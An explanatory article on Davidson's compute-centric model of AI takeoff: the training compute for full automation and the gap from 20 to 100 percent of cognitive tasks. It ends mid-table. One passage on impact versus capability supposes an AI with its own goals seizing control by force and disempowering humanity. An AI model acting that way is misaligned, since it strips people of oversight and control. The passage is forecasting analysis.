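# Compute-centric models of AI automation: the training compute for full automation and the gap from 20 percent to 100 percent

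## The question the framework asks and the terms it uses

Compute-centric models of AI automation are forecasts of when AI will be able to do all the mental work that people now do for pay. Their central quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to build an AI system from data. Each operation is called a FLOP, and the largest training run of early 2022 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Forecasters assume that, after an allowance for better algorithms, some amount of training compute would be enough for AI to do every mental task, and a smaller amount would be enough for 20 percent of them. The forecast then depends on the gap between these amounts and how fast training runs grow.

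The main example is the Full Takeoff Model, which Tom Davidson developed at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years would pass between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100 percent. The model also gives calendar dates for both milestones. Davidson released a draft in January 2023 and the report on 27 June 2023. He credits the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas. The research group Epoch AI coded the model and ran the simulations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own inputs and see how the results change.

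Davidson calls the years between the two milestones takeoff. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used the word for the step from human-level AI to AI far above human level. Davidson applies it to an earlier period because he thinks the larger disagreement is about how suddenly human-level AI would arrive. A short takeoff leaves little time for clear warnings of danger to appear and for anyone to act on them. It also makes it more likely that one company or government will have the most advanced systems before anyone else catches up.

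### Cognitive tasks and their weights

Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that the human brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. The definition excludes only physical labour, so it covers much more than office work. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at and listening to the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding second by second what to do next.

Since some tasks matter far more than others, Davidson weights each one by the money people earned doing it in 2020. The formula appears in *Takeoff speeds report*, the part of his work that sets out the basic framework:

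weight of a task = (what all workers earn while doing it) ÷ (what all workers earn in total)

In a hypothetical economy of two people, a lawyer earns $100 an hour and spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week drafting documents. A clerk earns $20 an hour and spends 20 of 40 hours on the same task. Drafting accounts for $1,400 of their combined weekly pay of $4,800, so its weight is 29 percent, although it takes up 37.5 percent of their hours. The model's tasks are the smallest steps into which a job divides, so Davidson does not have to score AI that can do part of a task.

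AI can "readily perform" a task if an organisation would profit from making the necessary changes to its software and workflow, and could finish them within a year if it prioritised them. Davidson leaves the cost of running the AI out of this definition because he expects it to be low. A chip that rented for $1 an hour could do about 10^14 operations a second. A standard estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so matching it would have cost roughly $10 an hour, and chip prices were falling. He concedes that heavy demand could push those prices back up, and that the first AI able to do some valuable task might be very expensive to run.

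To "readily automate" a task is harder, since it also takes enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Suppose an AI can readily perform half of all cognitive tasks, but there is only enough computing power to run one copy. Almost everyone keeps working, so AI cannot yet readily automate that half. Under Davidson's test, AI must be able to do more of the task than people did. If people write a billion emails a day, the copies together must be able to write more than a billion a day of similar quality. The number of copies needed can also rise as automation proceeds. If the people who used to write emails move into coding, replacing all the coders takes more copies.

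Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. One running copy is enough to meet the definition, and the "AI" may be many specialised systems working together. In the notes to the version of the report on Open Philanthropy's site, Davidson adds that the distinction between performing these tasks and automating them usually shifts the results by less than a year. This is because training an AI takes so much computing power that anyone able to do it can normally run a great many copies afterwards. That reasoning does not hold if AGI needs little training compute, since the stock of chips would then be small when it arrived.

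### Why the count starts at 20 percent

Davidson calls the choice of 20 percent fairly arbitrary. He rejects 5 percent because a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could reach it without broad progress in AI. Starting the measurement at 50 percent could leave out much of the relevant change, because AI might already be transforming the economy by then.

The starting point, AI that took over a fifth of the work people do, would be worth about $10 trillion a year, since world output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to labour. This estimate is rough. Many tasks have a physical part that AI alone cannot do, which makes the figure too high, but AI would probably do more of each task than the people it replaced, which makes it too low. By the same calculation, 1 percent of tasks is worth about $500 billion a year. Estimates of the whole AI market in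 2023 ran from $10 billion to $100 billion, so Davidson inferred that AI could not yet readily automate even 1 percent of tasks.

He also lists weaknesses in the measure. Nobody has a practical way to observe what percentage of tasks AI can perform. The economy does not consist of a fixed set of tasks, and AI will help to create new ones. Whether AI can do a task may also depend on whether neighbouring tasks are already automated, which the model does not account for. The percentages are therefore quantities in an economic model that should correspond to something in the world, but forecasters cannot check them as they would an unemployment rate. Because the model measures AI progress in these percentages, it can be used to estimate when AI could automate 30 percent of research, but not when AI would become better than people at deception.

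### Capabilities and economic impact

All of these milestones concern what AI could do. Firms may be slow to adopt a system that could automate a fifth of their work, and regulators may forbid it. Davidson therefore separates capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI's abilities improve, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI changes the economy or other parts of the world. He thinks impact takeoff is probably more important, but he trusts his forecasts of capabilities more, because forecasting impact requires the same assumptions plus others about regulation, equipment and the labour of fitting AI into existing organisations.

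Takeoff speed can be defined by AI's economic impact, which economists can at least measure. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Davidson also reports how long annual GDP growth takes to rise from 5 percent to 20 percent, compared with about 3 percent in recent years. But output can lag far behind AI's abilities. A shortage of machines and buildings can hold GDP down no matter how much cognitive work AI does, and dangerous capabilities may exist long before they affect economic statistics.

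In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, the post that announced the draft, Davidson guessed that capabilities would take about three years to go from 20 to 100 percent. He guessed that actual use would take about ten years to go from 20 percent of tasks to more than 95 percent, provided that AI does what its developers intend. Use would spread more slowly because workers and companies facing replacement would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions even to a system with a good record. Computers and the internet also took decades to affect growth noticeably.

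But impact could come faster than capability. A laboratory might keep its best systems for its own research and release them only once they were superhuman. Or regulation might keep AI out of most of the economy until a system with its own goals took control by force, and nearly all of the impact would then come at once. Davidson estimated about a 15 percent chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy by the time some AI could disempower humanity.

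The capability dates depend on some deployment, at least in AI laboratories and chip manufacturing, even though the two are defined separately. This is because AI in the model speeds up its own development by doing research and by raising output, and it can do neither while unused. Davidson expects short deployment delays in those industries because they face fewer regulations and don't need to win over a wary public.

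### Effective compute

The model represents the capability of AI by a single number, the effective compute in the largest training run so far:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Multiplying the last two factors gives the physical computation. At the chip price above, one dollar bought an hour of work at 10^14 operations a second, or 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, so $10 million bought 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the largest training run of the time. The software factor is the efficiency of algorithms relative to those of 2020 (the interactive model uses 2022). If researchers can now train a system with half the FLOP it would have needed in 2020, the software factor is 2, and the $10 million run counts as 7.2 × 10^24 effective FLOP.

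This way of counting treats every advance in algorithms as a reduction in the computation needed for training. Davidson assumes that experts in 2020 could have trained AGI with the ideas they already had, given enough computing power and two to five years to experiment with it. A reader who believes that AGI needs some insight that no amount of computation can replace will disagree with the framework here, and changing its numbers will not resolve the disagreement. The equation also omits training data as a separate input.

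Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a continuous growth rate is the speed at which a quantity's logarithm rises. Writing g for that rate:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Adding growth rates is exact only when the rates are continuous, meaning that a quantity growing at rate g for t years is multiplied by e^(gt). A continuous rate of 40 percent raises a quantity by 49 percent over a year.

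Davidson's first worked example supposes that AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms and that some weaker AI would take 10^30, a gap of six orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Spending grows at 30 percent a year, FLOP per dollar at 40 percent and software at 40 percent. These are continuous growth rates, so they add up to 110 percent, and effective compute triples every year, growing by about 0.48 OOMs. Solving e^(1.1t) = 10^6 gives t = 12.6, so AGI follows the weaker system by about 13 years. Treating the three figures as ordinary annual percentages would instead give growth of 1.3 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.55 times a year and a gap of nearly 15 years.

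The calculation divides a distance by a speed. Davidson calls the distance the effective FLOP gap when the weaker system is AI that can readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks. His best guess for this gap is 4 OOMs, which would take a little over eight years to cross at the speed in the example.

### What Davidson took from Bio Anchors and what he added

Most of this framework comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, known in the field as Bio Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky's summary in *Forecasting Transformative AI* reduces the method to asking how much it would cost to train an AI model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try.

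Cotra first estimated the training compute from several comparisons with biology, such as the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, and assigned each a probability. Then she projected when a developer could afford that much. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she assumed that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending doubles every two years after 2025 until it reaches 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. Her median date was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judged her premises impressively correct and her date about twenty years too late.

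Bio Anchors has a single threshold, and nothing AI does before reaching it affects the date. Davidson made two major changes. He replaced the steady trends in hardware and software with growth models from economics, in which progress depends on research spending. Spending rises as AGI comes closer, so progress speeds up. He also added a second threshold, for AI that can readily perform 20 percent of tasks, and modeled the levels between that and AGI. Systems well short of AGI can then take over part of the work of designing chips and algorithms, and the growth rates, which are fixed at 30, 40 and 40 percent in the worked example, rise as AI approaches AGI.

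## The compute needed to automate every cognitive task

Davidson's best guess is that training AGI would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This estimate is for the hypothetical project described in the previous section, in which experts with the ideas of 2020 get two to five years to design a training run. Davidson thinks they would be about equally likely to need more or less compute than this. Davidson found that this compute requirement affects takeoff speed more than any other input to the model.

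Such a training run would be about 330 billion times larger than the largest of early 2022. At the chip prices of the time, it would have cost about $2.8 quintillion, or 28,000 years of world output. The forecast therefore relies on better algorithms to reduce the physical computation required.

### Where the figure comes from

Cotra's median estimate for transformative AI was 10^35 FLOP. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson adds one order of magnitude because AI that can do every cognitive task should be harder to build than AI that transforms the economy.

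Much of the very wide range around the median comes from what Cotra calls horizon length, which is how much data a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. This takes almost no time for predicting the next word of a text, but might take months for managing a research project. Moving from a ten-second horizon to a one-month one multiplies the training compute by roughly 100,000. Davidson's post announcing the draft, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, puts Cotra's conservative long-horizon estimate at 10^38 FLOP.

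AGI could also need more computation than evolution used to produce humans. Cotra estimated that all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history performed around 10^41 FLOP, and gave a 10 percent chance that even this would not be enough. Davidson lowered that probability to 4 percent, according to a footnote in the version on Open Philanthropy's site.

He draws from this distribution when he runs the model thousands of times with random inputs. If a draw implies that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy or 5 percent of AI research and development, he redraws the other inputs but keeps the training requirement. He keeps it because Cotra had already adjusted her distribution to reflect that transformative AI did not seem close, and adjusting it again would count the same evidence twice.

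The base year is slightly inconsistent. The results page, *Monte Carlo analysis*, gives the same median of 10^36 but with 2022 algorithms. Davidson assumes that algorithms relevant to AGI double in efficiency every two and a half years, so the discrepancy is a factor of about 1.7, which hardly matters in a distribution spanning many orders of magnitude.

### Lower estimates

Davidson acknowledges that his median is higher than some people's, and he also ran the model with a median 100,000 times lower, near 10^31. Epoch AI presents this on its website as the aggressive version of the analysis.

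Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who wrote much of the explanation of the framework in Davidson's post, used a training requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, about a million times the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the comments on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Kokotajlo recalled experimenting with Cotra's spreadsheet for months and finding that he and Cotra disagreed most about the training requirement. He then published concrete descriptions of five systems that developers could build with 12 OOMs more compute, and asked why they would fall short of AGI. He also asked whether the same objections would apply to a smaller version with only six more OOMs. If they would not, most of the probability should lie well below 10^36.

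Another commenter in that thread guessed, without citing a survey, that the middle 70 percent of AI safety researchers would give figures between 10^29 and 10^33. He argued that Cotra's weights on her biological comparisons were arbitrary and that forecasters should have revised them as language models improved.

Matthew Barnett, another AI forecaster, put his median for transformative AI at about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about 3 OOMs. He started from a distribution he considered an upper bound and lowered it by a few OOMs. He judged the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to be worth about 3 OOMs of effective compute, so his median put transformative AI a little over two such steps beyond GPT-4. Converting his median to Davidson's units means multiplying by 2 to 8 for three years of algorithmic progress, depending on whether efficiency doubles every two and a half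 years or every year, and by another ten to move the target from transformative AI to AGI. The result is between 2 × 10^33 and 10^34 FLOP, only 2 or 3 OOMs from Davidson's estimate.

Some of the doubt concerns the comparison with the brain. David Schneider-Joseph reviewed Davidson's draft in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, and wrote that he would not be surprised if artificial networks, which have less noise, run faster and learn by a different method, could match the brain with 1 percent of its cortical synapses. Training compute grows roughly with the square of a network's size, so a network 100 times smaller would lower the requirement by about 4 OOMs, to 10^32.

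All these figures depend on judgments about brains, or about how much better AI gets with each increase in scale. A forecaster can instead work backwards from the share of research tasks AI already automates, as *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* later did.

### The compute needed to run AGI

Full automation also requires enough computing power to run a very large number of copies of the trained system. In the interactive model, one copy of AGI uses about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP per second, about 17 times the standard estimate for a human brain. Davidson's report rounds the AGI figure to 10^16.

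Running a copy of the model takes almost no compute compared with training it. A 10^36 FLOP training run lasting 100 days would use about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP per second. The same chips could then run about 7 trillion copies at once. Davidson, using somewhat different assumptions, calculates about 10 trillion.

This imbalance arises because training costs rise faster than running costs as models grow. Suppose a model has p parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. One step of running it takes about 1.5p operations. A training step takes about three times as many, and developers commonly use about 20 pieces of data per parameter, so for a horizon of one step:

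training compute = 3 × 1.5p × 20p = 90p²

A model ten times larger therefore needs ten times as much compute to run and 100 times as much to train. Longer horizons increase training compute further but don't change the compute per step. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* reports the same pattern in language models published since 2012, with a single use of a model usually taking close to the square root of its training compute.

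Davidson puts the point below which chips might be too scarce to run a useful workforce at about 10^28 FLOP of training.

### Trading training for thinking time

A developer with spare compute for running models can get better answers from a weaker model by having it generate many attempts at a problem, evaluate them and submit the best. Davidson cites an OpenAI result on mathematics problems, in which generating 100 solutions and choosing among them helped as much as making the model 30 times larger.

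He applies this to AGI with an example. A developer trains a model with 10^34 FLOP, 100 times less than AGI requires, and then runs it on enough computing power for 100 billion true AGIs. If the weaker model needs 100 times the computation to do the work of one AGI, the developer gets the output of 1 billion AGIs, using two extra OOMs of running compute to make up for the two missing OOMs of training compute.

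The one-for-one exchange rate is more optimistic than at least one measurement. Epoch AI found that AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that solves programming problems by writing many candidate programs, needed 1.5 OOMs of extra running compute to save one OOM of training compute. At that rate, the developer in the example would get the output of 100 million AGIs, which is still a huge workforce compared with the tens of thousands of people who were working on the algorithms of leading AI systems.

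Davidson estimates that using more runtime compute in place of training compute could shrink the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more. If the training requirement is 10^36 FLOP, including this trade in the model brings full automation forward by about five years. The effect is larger if the requirement is higher, since there will be more chips by the time developers get near it. His definition of AGI leaves the trade out, so AI could in principle automate every cognitive task before anyone had trained AGI as he defines it.

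How far the trade extends is unclear. Davidson thought that experiments supported a few OOMs and that it might in theory continue indefinitely. Schneider-Joseph built a simple theoretical model in which it stops at about 3 OOMs. He also noted that the version of Davidson's model he reviewed had the trade switched off, although it made a large difference to the results and developers would almost certainly use it.

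Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, appeared with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. By 2026 all the leading models worked this way. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published unusually clear figures for its model R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. During this training, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and its chains of reasoning grew much longer. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each problem then raised the score to 86.7 percent.

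Only the last gain is purely an example of Davidson's trade, because the same trained model used 64 times as much running compute. The larger gain came from training the model to make use of its thinking time. The framework would count much of that gain as better algorithms, so a forecaster who also counted it under the trade would predict AGI too early. Results from reasoning models therefore show that thinking time can make up for a good deal of training, at least in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. They are weaker evidence for a saving of 1 to 3 OOMs across all cognitive tasks, because generating many business strategies is of little use if nobody can tell which is best.

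### Whether any amount of compute would have been enough

The figure of 10^36 rests on the assumption that 2020 algorithms could have produced AGI at some scale. Nobody can test this directly, and the evidence from smaller problems is mixed.

Schneider-Joseph cites a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol of transformers, the neural networks on which current language models are built, and LSTMs, an older kind. Their fitted curves for the two approach the same minimum error as compute increases, which suggests that an LSTM with enough compute would match any transformer. On those curves, an LSTM needs about 10 times the compute to match a transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP, and about 1,400 times to match one trained with 10^36. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond any experiment. If it is even roughly right, LSTMs would have worked eventually, but no fixed multiplier could describe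 how much more compute they needed.

The evidence from chess is less favourable. Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman commissioned a comparison of Fritz, a chess program from 1998, with the 2021 version of Stockfish. Stockfish matched Fritz's play with 100 to 500 times less computation, depending on how far Fritz could search, but Fritz would have needed more than 10 OOMs of extra computation to match Stockfish's. The measured improvement over those 23 years is therefore far larger when the benchmark is the newer program's level of play.

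In Davidson's framework, the compute needed for any capability falls gradually, halving about every two years. Yet he notes that the first algorithm to achieve something new often uses several orders of magnitude less compute than any earlier algorithm would have needed. AGI would also be something that old algorithms could not do. In *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson lists this issue among his open questions and concedes that a better account of software progress might imply that 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms would not have been enough for AGI.

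The forecast could still be right despite that result, because developers will not be using 2020 algorithms. The compute required with the algorithms available at the time only has to fall until someone can afford it. But if it falls mainly through occasional discoveries, the growth of training runs is a poor predictor of when full automation will arrive.

Schneider-Joseph wrote that he would not be shocked if a new prompting trick or architecture brought AI to full automation within a few years. His example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. He considered it a change in kind that measures of algorithmic efficiency would miss, and it later became the basis of reasoning models. Whether chain of thought would count against the premise is debatable. Experts with a huge computer and up to five years to experiment might have found it, and Davidson does not make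 clear how much they may invent before they are no longer using 2020 algorithms.

A commenter on Davidson's post raised the opposite possibility, that current designs are inadequate and developers would have to search for a better one by building full-size candidates that fail. The 10^36 figure covers only the final run, so it excludes the compute used in this search. A million full-size failures would add 6 OOMs, but the actual increase should be far smaller because researchers can usually test designs at small scale first.

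Davidson's framework assumes that AGI comes from improving and scaling up current approaches, and stating this openly is his main answer to worries about missing methods. He found the specific arguments for sudden jumps unconvincing, but he still gave about a 6 percent chance to a jump around human-level ability equal to more than ten years of progress at earlier rates.

Data is a more practical difficulty. If a model runs at 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP per second and training takes three times as much compute as running, a 10^36 FLOP training run would take in about 2 × 10^19 seconds of experience. That is over 600 billion years, roughly the combined lifetimes of everyone now alive. Better algorithms would reduce this, and a model can reuse material or practise in simulations, but someone still has to supply material that teaches the relevant skills. For long tasks, this means environments where an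 AI can act for days or months and find out whether it succeeded.

Davidson agrees that leaving data out of the model is a limitation. He suggests a fuller model would let developers make progress with either more computation or better data. Rising investment and help from AI would increase the supply of data much as they increase the supply of chips. But high-quality data, unlike the other inputs, was not already doubling every one to three years, so he thinks takeoff could be either slower or faster than the model predicts. In his own forecast, he lengthened takeoff by about 30 percent to allow for several kinds of friction, including the work of gathering data.

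## Estimating the gap between 20 percent and full automation

The training requirement sets the model's upper threshold, for full automation. The lower threshold, for automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks, also depends on the effective FLOP gap. Davidson's best guess of 4 OOMs for the gap puts the lower threshold at 10^32 FLOP, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. Only the training requirement affects takeoff speed more than the gap does.

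The roboticist Hans Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape that AI is slowly flooding, with arithmetic under water and science on high ground. In Davidson's version, the area of each piece of land represents the money people earned from a task in 2020, and its height represents the effective compute needed to train AI that can do it. The gap is how much further the water has to rise to cover all the land after it has covered a fifth.

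*Takeoff speeds report* lists eight considerations that bear on this distance. Davidson gives each one a weight from 1 to 5.

### The limits set by AGI and by the AI of 2022

If existing AI cannot yet perform 20 percent of tasks, the gap must be smaller than the distance from existing AI to AGI. The largest training run of early 2022 used 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10^36, so the gap can be at most about 11.5 OOMs, which he rounds to 12. (Davidson's published summary gives a limit of 7.5 OOMs from the same two numbers, apparently by mistake.) He gives this consideration the highest weight, 5. It has little effect at his median, but it rules out large gaps if AGI needs much less compute.

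The abilities of AI in 2022 suggest a smaller maximum gap, and Davidson gives this evidence a weight of 3. After reading papers on how performance improves with scale and trying GPT-2 and GPT-3, he judged that 300 times more effective compute than the largest training run, or about 10^27 FLOP, would not be enough to automate 20 percent of tasks. That makes the gap less than 9 OOMs. He would probably put the 20 percent threshold above 10^28 FLOP, which makes the gap less than 8 OOMs.

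Davidson checks this with a rough extrapolation. Market estimates suggested that the economic value of AI was doubling roughly every two years, while the largest training run grew about tenfold over the same period. If AI in 2022 could already perform 1 percent of tasks, which is a generous assumption, getting to 20 percent would take 4.3 doublings of value and therefore 4.3 OOMs of compute, or about 6 × 10^28 FLOP. Davidson states the result as more than 3 × 10^28 FLOP. He did not know how reliable the market estimates were.

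### Differences between kinds of task

Horizon length, which causes much of the uncertainty about the AGI requirement, could also make some tasks need far more training compute than others. If a one-second horizon were enough to automate some work but AGI needed a one-year horizon and a model at least as large, AGI would take at least about 30 million times more training compute, a gap of 7.5 OOMs. Davidson expects a smaller difference in horizons, because the first fifth of tasks will probably need more than one second and AGI less than a year. He settles on a gap of more than 5 OOMs. He gives this estimate a weight of only 2, because he considers the concept of horizon length debatable and doesn't know whether the two systems would have very different horizons.

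Tasks also differ in how well they suit AI, and Davidson gives these differences a weight of 4. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he lists features that make a task easier for AI than its difficulty for people would suggest. The task may have plentiful examples or resemble what the model did in training. It may reward memorising a great deal or never losing concentration. Its answers may be easier to check than to find. Mistakes may also do less harm, which is why an AI that drafts emails can be wrong far more often than one that drives a car.

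To estimate the gap, Davidson used the researcher Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-style language models' scores on a set of benchmarks. When Finnveden extended the trends as straight lines, the models passed 90 percent on the first benchmark with about 4 OOMs less training compute than on the last. With S-shaped curves, the difference was about 5 OOMs. One benchmark was text completion, which is almost exactly what the models train on, and leaving it out brings the estimate to about 4 OOMs.

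Davidson then subtracts one OOM because developers had since learned to divide training compute better between model size and data, so each improvement would take less compute. He adds two because researchers tend to choose benchmarks of suitable difficulty for current models, while paid work is much more varied and not all of it involves language. The result is 4 − 1 + 2 = 5 OOMs, with 3 as a lower bound.

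Finnveden's figures leave out the benchmark on which models did worst, which makes the spread too small. But they also measure the distance from the first benchmark solved to the last, which makes them too large as estimates of Davidson's gap, because that gap begins only when AI can do 20 percent of all work.

The training method can affect the compute required as much as the task does. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, had 117 million parameters and took about 10^19 FLOP. DeepMind trained AlphaStar by reinforcement learning against a league of other versions of itself, which gave noisier data and probably involved a longer horizon. If some jobs require this kind of training while a language model of similar size is enough for others, this difference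 alone would make the gap more than 4 OOMs. Davidson therefore considers a total of 8 OOMs plausible.

### Improvement within one domain

Davidson also asks how much extra compute AI needs to go from poor to excellent at a single kind of work, and he gives the answer a weight of 3. GPT-3 used about 100 times more training compute than GPT-2. He allows another factor of 3 for better algorithms, which makes the step between them about 2.5 OOMs. His impression was that AI able to perform 20 percent of language tasks would need about two more steps of that size to perform all of them, for a gap of 5 OOMs. Better use of data reduces this to about 4.

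The board game Go allows a direct comparison between AI systems and people through Elo ratings, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. The best player in the world is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of training compute raised the rating of DeepMind's AlphaGo systems by 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range took between 4 and 9 doublings, or about 1 to 3 OOMs. However, only players near professional strength can earn money from the game. The range from that level to the best player is about 1,400 points, or between 0.5 and 1.5 OOMs of training compute.

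Davidson treats both results as underestimates because crossing the human range in one domain is easier than crossing it in all of them. He gives 4 OOMs as a soft lower bound and 5 as a very tentative best guess.

Schneider-Joseph thinks this kind of evidence is irrelevant. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, he points out that AI had already passed the best humans in some domains before it could do anything useful in others. How quickly it crossed the human range in Go is therefore weak evidence of how much longer the hardest jobs will take to automate. He asked Davidson to explain the connection or remove much of the evidence. Davidson kept it. The GPT comparison is more defensible than the Go comparison because language tasks make up a large part of cognitive work.

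### Brains and intelligence

Comparing animal brains is another way to estimate how much ability improves with scale. Human brains have about three times the computing power of chimpanzee brains, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software". Together, these make a human brain roughly equivalent to a chimpanzee brain ten times larger. Since training compute rises with the square of model size, the step from chimpanzee to human corresponds to 2 OOMs of training compute. Counting only the computation each brain performs while learning gives about 1 OOM, because humans and chimpanzees learn for about the same length of time.

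If the step from chimpanzee to human is enough to cross the gap, the gap is 1 to 2 OOMs. Davidson also considers rats, whose brains have about 100 times fewer synapses than human brains. He finds it conceivable that rats could do a fifth of cognitive tasks if evolution had selected them for it, which would imply a gap of 4 to 6 OOMs. He thinks the chimpanzee is the more plausible starting point. His best guess from the animal comparisons is about 3 OOMs, which he gives a weight of 2.

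The comparison between people, which gets a weight of 3, starts from the correlation between brain volume and IQ. Davidson takes the argument largely from Paul Christiano. It has these steps:

1. Davidson spent a few hours reading studies of brain volume and concluded that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points.
2. He assumes that a brain's computing power is proportional to its volume, and that enlarging an AI model has the same effect on its intelligence as enlarging a brain.
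3. A tenfold increase in size consists of about 24 successive increases of 10 percent, since 1.1^24.2 = 10. At 4.5 points each, they add about 110 points.
4. Going from an IQ of 45 to 155 seems enough to go from performing less than 20 percent of cognitive tasks to performing all of them.
5. A model ten times larger needs 10² = 100 times more training compute, so the gap is 2 OOMs.

Other assumptions make the gap smaller. People with larger brains don't get more years of experience to learn from. If the same holds for AI, a tenfold increase in size needs only ten times more training compute, and the gap is 1 OOM. Using the range from IQ 70 to 125 also halves the gap, and both changes together reduce it to about 0.5 OOM. Davidson found only one study that counted neurons in human brains of different sizes, Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), and it suggests that larger brains have fewer neurons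 per unit of volume. In that case, each 10 percent increase in computing power would add 5.8 IQ points instead of 4.5, so fewer increases would be needed.

Step 3 extrapolates from studies of living people, which compare brains that differ by tens of percent, to a tenfold difference. Davidson's summary describes this as extrapolating "heroically". He takes the calculation to imply a gap of about 1 OOM, but raises his best guess to between 2 and 3 OOMs because the argument doesn't account for how unevenly AI's abilities develop.

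Schneider-Joseph objects to applying the square law to differences between people. He agrees that it might hold between species, since animals with more cortical neurons seem to take longer to develop. Cats, with about 250 million cortical neurons, reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist at 2 weeks, while humans, with 16.3 billion, reach it at 8 months. But he knows of no such pattern within a species, so he would halve the lower bound from the IQ argument. Even in his comparison between species, development time grows more slowly than neuron count. Humans have about 65 times as many cortical neurons as cats but take only about 17 times as long to reach the same stage.

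### Why uneven strengths undermine the comparison with IQ

AI that is much less capable than people overall may still do a fifth of their work, if that fifth happens to suit it. The IQ argument relies on the assumption that all minds fit on one scale, so that if a person with an IQ of 45 can do very little paid work, an AI at the same level can do very little too. But abilities differ by task. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which that person cannot do mentally.

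The lower threshold would then be well below where the IQ argument puts it. The upper threshold may also be higher, which would widen the gap further. AGI has to perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks, including those for which evolution prepared humans well but training prepares AI poorly. An AI with the equivalent of an IQ of 155 in most respects might still fail at some of these tasks.

Schneider-Joseph describes this with a chart whose horizontal axis is the IQ a person needs for a task and whose vertical axis is how hard the task is for machines compared with people. The IQ argument covers only the horizontal distance, but automation has to cover tasks that are hard in both ways. He accepts the result as a lower bound, and possibly a very loose one. In his post announcing the draft, Davidson concedes that the evidence from chimpanzees and IQ "completely" ignores AI's advantage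 at certain tasks.

Schneider-Joseph also mentions that AI might become so strong in some domains that it could work around its weaknesses in others, as people overcome their slowness by building vehicles. The last tasks would then not need to wait until AI was naturally good at them, which could make the comparison with brains somewhat more convincing.

### The difficulty of automating part of a job

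The last consideration lowers the estimate, and Davidson gives it a weight of 4. Before AGI, AI will mostly take over parts of jobs, and handing over one part can be awkward. Preparing a presentation involves research, planning, writing, checking and delivery. An AI that could write the presentation only from a plan in a particular format would save little time if someone had to produce that plan first. Davidson cites a 2018 study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, which found that machine learning could do some tasks in most occupations but all tasks in few, and that realising the benefit usually meant redesigning jobs.

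Davidson illustrates the consequence with a toy model. There are 100 basic tasks, and every job uses 90 of them. AI can't usefully take over any part of a job until it can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the basic tasks in random order, a typical job reaches this point when AI can do about 89 of the 100. AI therefore has almost no practical use until it can do nearly all the basic tasks, and then all jobs become automatable at nearly the same time.

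The one-year limit in his definition of "readily perform" strengthens the effect, because a system that needed five years of reorganisation to be useful would not count towards the 20 percent. Practical barriers therefore narrow the gap by raising the lower threshold, without making AGI easier to build.

Schneider-Joseph doubts that a smaller gap can represent delays in deployment. Both shorten takeoff, but they may produce very different paths. In some runs of the model, better AI speeds up research so much that progress keeps accelerating towards a near-vertical rise. That can happen only if the delay between inventing a system and using it shrinks towards zero, and he asked Davidson either to defend that assumption or to model the delay directly. In his published summary, Davidson acknowledges that the model has no such delay and says that better AI may shorten the actual delay, an effect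 that the fixed one-year allowance does not capture.

### How the estimates combine

The table gives Davidson's conclusions and weights from *Takeoff speeds report*.

| Consideration | What it implies about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement for AGI | Upper limit, about 12 OOMs at his median | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | Upper limit of about 8 to 9 OOMs | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 OOMs | 2, or more if AGI needs a great deal of compute |
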